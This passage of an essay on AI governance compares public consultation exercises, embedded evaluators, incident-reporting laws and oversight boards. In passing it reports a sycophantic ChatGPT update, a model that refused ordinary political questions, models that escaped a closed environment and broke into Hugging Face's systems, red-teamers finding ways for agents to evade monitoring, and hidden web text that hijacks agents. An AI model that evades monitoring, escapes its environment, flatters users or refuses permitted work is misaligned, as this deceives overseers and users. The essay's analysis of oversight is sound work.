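| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as people rated it (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as people rated it (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |

The first three differences are negligible. The fourth is only just statistically significant, and a lead of 22 Elo points means that raters would prefer the standard model about 53% of the time. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. The reduction in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

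When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists are sure it was real, while the standard model declined to answer. But the public's model refused ordinary political questions more often, apparently because it had learned to be impartial. As a result, its answers matched those of each political group in America slightly less closely than the standard model's did.

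The experiment showed that a developer can train a model on public input without making it noticeably less capable. It gives weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted because, as Huang and colleagues acknowledged, they had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. They also trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the smaller differences between the models could be due to chance in training.

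### How much of it reached Claude

Very little of the public constitution is known to have been used in Claude. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, which encouraged respect for disability rights. Anthropic did not replace its own principles with the public's 95 ideas.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore returned to the experiment in 2026, after Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that January. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she objects that a small internal team wrote the constitution with help from the model and a few outside experts, but not from Claude's users. Anthropic can reach those users. Landemore notes that in 2025 it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 of them in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for.

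Anthropic had good reasons not to adopt the 2023 document whole. A thousand Americans cannot represent users worldwide, and the document had no rule for resolving conflicts between its principles. But Anthropic's staff are not representative of its users either, and the results do not support the worry that public principles would make the product worse. Landemore treats the lower bias scores as evidence that public input can improve a model, but one set of bias scores cannot establish that, particularly as raters found the public's model slightly less harmless.

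### OpenAI's ranking study

After rolling back a sycophantic update to ChatGPT in April 2025, OpenAI promised to explore democratic feedback on the chatbot's default behaviour. Four months later it published *Collective alignment* (2025), which compared the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the company's Model Spec. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language.

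OpenAI showed each participant five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible responses to each. GPT-4o wrote one response, and OpenAI generated the other three to represent different opinions about the best answer. Participants ranked the four, explained their ranking, and wrote and scored criteria for a good answer. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

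OpenAI built a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model instructed to rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

An average of 80% can hide a lot of disagreement on the difficult subjects. If people agreed with the ranker on 90% of comparisons in three-quarters of the study and only 50% in the rest, the average would be 80%. It would also help to know how often participants agreed with each other. If two of them typically agreed 80% of the time, the Model Spec would be about as close to a given person's views as another person's views are, and OpenAI could hardly do better with a single set of rules.

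The ranker itself may have raised the agreement figure. OpenAI warns that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. It could have chosen answers people like even where the text supported different ones. Another model might interpret the same vague sentence differently and produce a different level of agreement.

OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Spec in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model proposed new wording, and OpenAI tested whether the ranker then agreed with participants more often. In the second, a researcher proposed changes after reading the rankings and explanations, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported those changes. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, but no researcher could read a million participants' answers this way. For one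 conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to pay attention to an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review, with these results:

- **Adopted.** OpenAI accepted some of the proposals for the next version of the Spec. It distinguished clarifications, where the Spec already agreed with participants but its wording was ambiguous, from changes of principle.
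- **Deferred.** It left some proposals for later work.
- **Refused.** It set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. In explaining its caution, it pointed to political persuasion aimed at particular people on a large scale, and to erotica, which participants had judged without considering children's safety or emotional reliance.

OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules in its Model Spec, so public input had the least influence over the hard rules that bind everyone.

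### Why ranking responses is not deliberation

Participants in OpenAI's study worked alone. Nobody challenged the explanations they wrote, and they did not hear from people whom their preferred answers would have harmed. OpenAI concedes in its list of limitations that participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that better methods would need to give them more context and more time to deliberate.

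OpenAI's participants ranked replies without discussing them. A person who ranks four replies to a request for an erotic story is likely to imagine an adult asking for it. In a discussion, a parent might ask how the chatbot would know the user's age, and someone else might describe a friend who had become attached to a chatbot. The first person could still favour allowing the story, but would now have to say what safeguards it needed. American participants in Meta's forum became distinctly less willing to let chatbots use past conversations secretly, which shows that such exchanges can change opinions. OpenAI collected each ranking only once, so its study could not detect such a change.

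The rankings still have advantages over ratings in ChatGPT. Participants compared four answers and had to give reasons. They were usually judging answers to somebody else's question, so answers that flattered the person asking would have appealed to them less. OpenAI could also trace each proposal to particular conversations. Deliberation would have added the most on subjects where participants disagreed with the Spec, and OpenAI could have sent only those to a panel.

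### Who picks the question and who keeps the decision

Critics of company-sponsored deliberation suspect that companies choose questions they are comfortable with, take credit for asking them and then act as they would have anyway. Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, reviewed the purpose, design, conduct and outcomes of the projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had commissioned. The table compares the four exercises on similar points.

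| Exercise | Who set the agenda | Did people discuss it? | Who interpreted the answers | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot forum | Meta and its partners | Yes | Stanford, then Meta | No named change to a model |
| Industry-Wide Forum | The companies and Stanford | Yes | Stanford, then each company | No named change to a product |
| Collective Constitutional AI | The researchers, though participants wrote most of the statements | They voted on each other's statements | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | An experimental model and one principle for Claude 3 |
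| OpenAI's ranking study | OpenAI | No | AI models, researchers and internal reviewers | Some changes to the Model Spec |

The exercises with the most discussion had the least visible effect on a model. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the result has a plausible explanation. Engineers can turn a ranking of actual responses, or a sentence such as "AI should be respectful", into training data or a line in a specification, but they can do little with the finding that people value transparency. A forum that discussed and then ranked real chatbot answers could give a company considered opinions in a form it could use.

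The criticism about agendas is partly fair. Meta did ask the public whether people's data could be used without their knowledge, and the answer could have cost it money. But none of the four exercises asked the public about the company decisions that caused the most trouble in 2025 and 2026, such as how much weight training should give to users' approval, or when staff should call the police. Those decisions affect revenue and legal risk, and companies have kept them for their executives.

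Companies also have a reasonable case for keeping the final decision. OpenAI argued that its reviewers had to consider dangers that individual prompts could not show, such as mass manipulation, and whether a model could reliably follow a proposed rule. Its explanation suggests that participants wanted looser rules than the company did on some sensitive subjects. If their rankings had been binding, the exercise might have weakened safeguards that protect people who never took part. The company, unlike the participants, also has to answer to courts and regulators for what its model does.

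The public can benefit from being consulted even when it has no power to decide. Anthropic argued that public input makes the development of models more representative, accountable and transparent. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* points to the gap between the technology companies are building and the public's understanding of it. Meta's participants did learn about the technology. The share who could say what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose by between 16 and 21 percentage points in Germany, Spain and the United States.

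In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) see Meta's forums and Anthropic's experiment as promising first steps, and think democratic processes are particularly valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole. Landemore is more critical of the companies' efforts. In 2023 she advised an OpenAI programme that paid ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of consulting the public. She writes that the programme never led to anything close to what OpenAI's reach would allow, and describes Meta's forums on AI as "one-off pilots measuring sentiment".

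A company can keep the final decision and still let outsiders check how it used the public's advice. Huang and colleagues published the statements, the votes and the code used to select principles. OpenAI released its participants' rankings and explained some of its refusals, but held its internal review in private. Independent partners also help. The Collective Intelligence Project, for example, took no funding from the developers it worked with, according to Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley*. Meta has accounted for less, publishing what participants thought but not which of their views it accepted. Some proposals would give such panels binding power, which would remove the company's discretion altogether.

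Interpreting participants' answers will become a bigger problem if these exercises grow. Landemore wants the companies to consult hundreds of millions of people through their chatbots, since no government can reach so many at once, and then hold slower deliberation among people. AI models would have to summarise the answers from the first stage. She acknowledges the danger, citing an investigation by The Economist which found that 25 leading models often held more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries and tended to flatten moral differences. OpenAI's study had a small version of this problem, because models helped to draft and check the proposed rules and nobody took the final wording back to the participants. OpenAI could have tested the wording easily by asking even 50 of them whether it matched what they had meant.

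## Outside assessors, reporting laws and panels with binding power

The companies that consulted the public kept the final decision, and outsiders could seldom check what they did with the advice. Several newer arrangements carry information or authority from one mechanism to another. Independent assessors now work inside some AI companies, where they help notice errors and check repairs. Reporting laws and programmes for disclosing flaws help information reach someone who can act on it, which is the second step of correction. A panel with binding power would move the final decision from the company to the panel.

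### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. These tests also reveal little about a company's practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

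In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents, had begun work. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information from their reports but cannot veto publication (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*).

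A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with a narrower task. The table compares the METR team at Anthropic with the two OpenAI assessors that have described their terms most fully.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
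| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request it, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |

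OpenAI's agreement with METR covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work.

OpenAI's assessors don't have the access that Altman promised. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for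 such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

These restrictions matter for the kinds of error developers have already made. Before the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flattering, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although some of its staff were discussing the problem on Slack. Transluce's review is well designed to find a missing test like this, but an assessor who could also read the Slack messages would have learned that staff already suspected a fault.

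Transluce also could not publish anything about a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled before release, if OpenAI kept using it internally. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If a reviewer told Apollo that managers had overruled a warning, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report that OpenAI refused and explain how the refusal limited the conclusions. That right is useful, but readers might never learn what the warning was about.

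METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It may already have planned this change, but a customer could not have discovered the gap.

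### What METR could tell the public about Anthropic

METR's most substantial report from inside Anthropic appeared on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included some fifteen staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

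METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to state its main conclusions about risk and to describe the important evidence that was missing.

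A few weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had assessed another part of Anthropic's safety work on terms that looked worse, because the company could veto their review. Anthropic cut nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, whereas the later team saw a great deal of other private data. Deeper access gives assessors better grounds for their conclusions but also exposes them to more secrets, so readers may have to take more on trust.

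METR disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company has an interest in finding that it hasn't reached its own threshold, and only an outsider who had seen the private evidence could have challenged that judgment on equal terms.

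### Capture, secrets and the duty to act

The assessors depend on the companies they assess. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

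Money is less of a problem for METR, which is funded by donations. It refuses gifts from employees of leading AI companies and has not accepted funding from the companies themselves, though it uses large amounts of free computing from them. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic's other large partner is the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic expects each company to invest at least $1 billion over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better.

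More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Accenture seems to fail that condition, since it formed a business group with Anthropic in 2025 to bring Claude to large corporate customers. Its assessors could still do honest work, but a harsh report would hurt Accenture's fee and its sales.

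Capture can also affect which subjects get assessed. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people. OpenAI's first agreements cover alignment, monitoring and safeguards, but not emotional dependence on ChatGPT or the rule for calling the police, which are the subjects of most of the lawsuits against the company.

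Companies reasonably worry about leaks, because an assessor who has seen their secrets becomes a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to some public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Embedding assessors reduces this danger, because they can read the material on the company's own machines instead of taking copies away. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes the same argument and also recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalation.

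Transluce has the clearest route from an outside assessor to a body with binding power. Under its agreement with OpenAI, it will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has the authority to delay a launch. Disputes over access or redaction can also go to the committee. But the published terms don't require the committee to reply to a finding or set a date by which OpenAI must fix a fault. For now, these assessors help much more with noticing and checking errors than with deciding what to do about them.

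### What the law makes a developer report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report "critical safety incidents". The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
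| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The EU also has a separate duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but has postponed it until December 2027 for most of them. Illinois passed SB 315, a law similar to California's, in July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

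The American fines are tiny for the largest companies. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, while a fine of 3% of that revenue would be $1.5 billion. Publicity and the risk of a lawsuit probably do more than the American fines to make large companies comply.

What a company has to report depends on the definition of an incident, and California's is narrow. It covers four things:

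- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which has the same definition as in the law's whistleblower rules;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, to include the death of one person, serious harm to someone's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, even if the AI system contributed only indirectly.

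### Would the earlier cases have counted?

OpenAI would not have had to report the flattering update of April 2025 under California's law, because the model did not deceive OpenAI and nobody has linked the update to catastrophic harm. If the chatbot's praise had led someone in Europe to stop taking medication and become seriously ill, OpenAI would have had to report it there, but the company probably would not have known about it at the time. Requiring companies to report the problems they know about does little to help them notice problems, and it may even slightly discourage them from looking.

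GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would not have met either definition, because OpenAI found them in tests and they harmed no users. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems come closer to meeting one. A prosecutor could argue that escaping a closed environment counts as deceiving the developer to get around its controls, but would also have to show that the escape revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

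An overruled warning is not an incident under any of these laws. When OpenAI's leaders decided in June 2025 not to call the police about a user in Tumbler Ridge, nobody had been hurt and nobody had lost control of the model. The later shooting did not reach California's threshold of more than 50 casualties. A similar shooting in Europe might be reportable if the chatbot had contributed to it, but the report would come only after people had been hurt.

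Lowering the reporting thresholds alone would produce far more reports than officials could read. If companies had to report each of the roughly 4 million harmful conversations about suicide that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for 2025, officials would receive almost 11,000 reports a day. It would be more practical to require companies to publish every quarter the share of sampled conversations that contained sycophancy or missed signs of a crisis. A regulator could then notice a jump without waiting for a death. Companies would have to measure these rates the same way for them to be comparable.

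Illinois's audits may help with the last step, checking, since an auditor can ask whether a promised safeguard exists. But if auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they will miss a mistaken aim for the same reason that compliance evaluations do.

### Reports from people outside

Outsiders are the first to find many faults, either by accident or by looking for them. In 2023 researchers told ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, and it eventually began to print passages from its training data, including real people's contact details. They informed OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, a common practice in computer security. Companies have inboxes, rules and rewards for reports of faults in ordinary software, but Rao and colleagues found that it is often unclear how to report a model's behaviour.

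In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed to adapt the security system to general-purpose AI. The proposal has three parts:

1. People who find a flaw fill in a standard report, which states the system and version, how to reproduce the behaviour, what harm it could do and whom it affects. They also follow agreed rules of good conduct while testing.
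2. Developers accept reports about a broad range of flaws, not only security holes, and promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith or close their accounts.
3. A coordination centre passes each report to everyone who may need it, including other developers, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often defeats another's.

The third part would improve the most on ordinary market feedback, because a complaint to OpenAI doesn't reach Google, even if Google's model has the same fault. Standard reports would also have helped Anthropic trace its bugs in August 2025. Fifty reports listing the platform, time and exact prompt might have shown that the failures came from particular servers.

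Some AI companies now pay outsiders to find some kinds of safety problems. OpenAI's original bug bounty, in 2023, excluded complaints about what its models said. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many dangerous questions. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a separate bounty for safety problems, such as hidden text on a web page that takes control of a user's agent. An attack of that kind must work at least half the time to qualify.

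That is a sensible filter for attacks but a poor one for behaviour errors. Anthropic's routing bug affected only 0.8% of requests at first, and the harm from a flattering answer depends on whom it reaches and how often, not on whether anyone can trigger it on demand. A person who noticed in April 2025 that ChatGPT praised terrible ideas could not have claimed a bounty for reporting it, important as the report would have been. California accepts reports from the public as well as from developers, but only about critical safety incidents, so that channel would not have helped either.

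A broader programme would attract many weak reports. If a company received 10,000 a month and each took 15 minutes to review, it would need about 16 full-time reviewers. The largest developers could afford this, and AI models could sort the reports, but it would be a heavy burden on a small developer.

### Panels that could bind a company

These channels all leave the developer in charge of its decisions. In *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021), the technology researcher Aviv Ovadya argued that the rules of large online platforms should not be left to chief executives or partisan governments. Ovadya proposed that a platform hand its most disputed questions to an assembly chosen by lot from the people affected by the platform's rules. An independent organisation would run the assembly, the members would hear from the company and its critics, and the company would commit in advance to act on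 the result.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) later applied the idea to AI, ranking arrangements by how much authority a democratic process takes over from the company. At the low end, the process only informs executives. Higher up, its decisions take effect unless the company has a strong reason to refuse, and at the top the public also decides which questions to consider. A company can move up the scale one type of decision at a time, starting with a rule where mistakes would do limited damage.

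Choosing the questions may matter as much as answering them. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent Citizens' Council has chosen the subjects for new citizens' assemblies since 2019 and followed up on their recommendations. The organisers draw its members from earlier assemblies. The regional parliament keeps the final vote, so the recommendations aren't binding, but politicians can't keep an awkward subject off the agenda. Knight and Johnson would recognise this control over the agenda as a second-order power.

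If a company is bound by the public's view, the public may be wrong, as OpenAI thought participants in its ranking study were about erotica. One way to limit this risk is to let a panel tighten rules or order rollbacks on its own authority, but require the company's agreement to loosen a safeguard. This would still allow some harmful rules, because restrictions can also do harm. For example, a model could refuse to discuss suicide with someone who needs to talk.

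From 2009, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its terms, and the result was binding if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, 668,872 people voted, and 88% of them opposed a set of changes that included abolishing such votes. Facebook went ahead because the voters were less than 0.1% of its billion or so users. The turnout requirement was so high that users could never have blocked a change. A panel chosen by lot avoids this problem because it needs a few hundred willing people instead of 300 million.

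### The record of Meta's Oversight Board

No AI company has yet agreed to be bound by a citizens' panel, so the best evidence on how a binding promise works comes from an expert body, the Oversight Board. Facebook, now Meta, set it up in 2020 to review the company's decisions about what people may post. Its members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians. Meta funds the board through a trust and cannot take the money back, which gives the board stronger protection than any of the AI assessors have.

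The board's decisions on individual posts are binding on Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. Its recommendations about Meta's rules are advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

Meta has generally obeyed the board's binding decisions, but there are few of them. According to the board's annual report for 2022, users sent it nearly 1.3 million appeals. It published 12 decisions, about one for every 108,000 appeals, and overturned Meta in nine of them. In 2023, with a faster procedure for simple cases, it issued 53 decisions and overturned Meta in about 90% of them. The board picks cases that look doubtful, and Meta often reverses itself as soon as the board selects one, evidently because selection prompts it to review the post again. These rates are therefore a poor measure of how often Meta errs.

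The board's advice has had a wider effect. By the end of 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations, and by its count Meta had carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of them. "Progress" can mean very little, and Meta may accept easy recommendations more readily than difficult ones. Still, this record is better than that of any public forum on AI, and a likely reason is that Meta must answer each recommendation by a deadline.

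In 2023 the board ruled that Meta should have removed a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, which was not binding. Meta took down the video, as the ruling required, but declined to suspend the accounts.

Meta also controls much of what the board knows and when it is consulted. When the board reviewed Facebook's ban on Donald Trump in 2021, the company refused to answer seven of its 46 questions. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting the board. Three months later the board criticised Meta for acting hastily but could not reverse the policy.

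An AI company that copied the design of Meta's Oversight Board exactly would give up very little power. Restoring a deleted post repairs much of the harm to its author, but by the time a board rules on a chatbot's answer, the user has already read the answer and perhaps acted on it. The important decisions in AI concern rules, training signals and releases, and Meta's board can only advise on the equivalent matters.

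Speed is another difficulty. The board allows itself 90 days for a standard case, and its review of Meta's special treatment of prominent users took more than a year, though it can decide urgent cases within 30 days. Like a citizens' assembly, a panel working at the board's usual pace would be better suited to lasting policies than to individual models.

### When everyone is watching

A company could eventually have embedded assessors, state auditors, a public inbox for flaws and a citizens' panel, along with its own safety staff. More observers should notice more errors, but each may assume that another will raise the alarm. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose that *n* people all gain *b* if at least one of them acts, and that acting costs *c*, which is less than *b*. If they cannot coordinate and all follow the same strategy,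 the probability that nobody acts is

(c/b)ⁿᐟ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾

If the burden of acting is a fifth of what each person gains when someone acts, two observers will both stay silent 4% of the time, and five will all stay silent about 13% of the time. Real assessors have professional duties that this calculation leaves out, but when a company launches a doubtful product, each observer still has a reason to let someone else challenge it.

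Anthropic says that embedded evaluators do not reduce its own responsibility for the safety of its models. A company could put that principle into practice by naming one executive who must answer each finding in writing by a fixed date, and by sending unanswered findings to the board of directors. Meta's 60-day rule already does something similar for the Oversight Board's advice. The executive could still reject a finding, but could not later claim that someone else was responsible for dealing with it.
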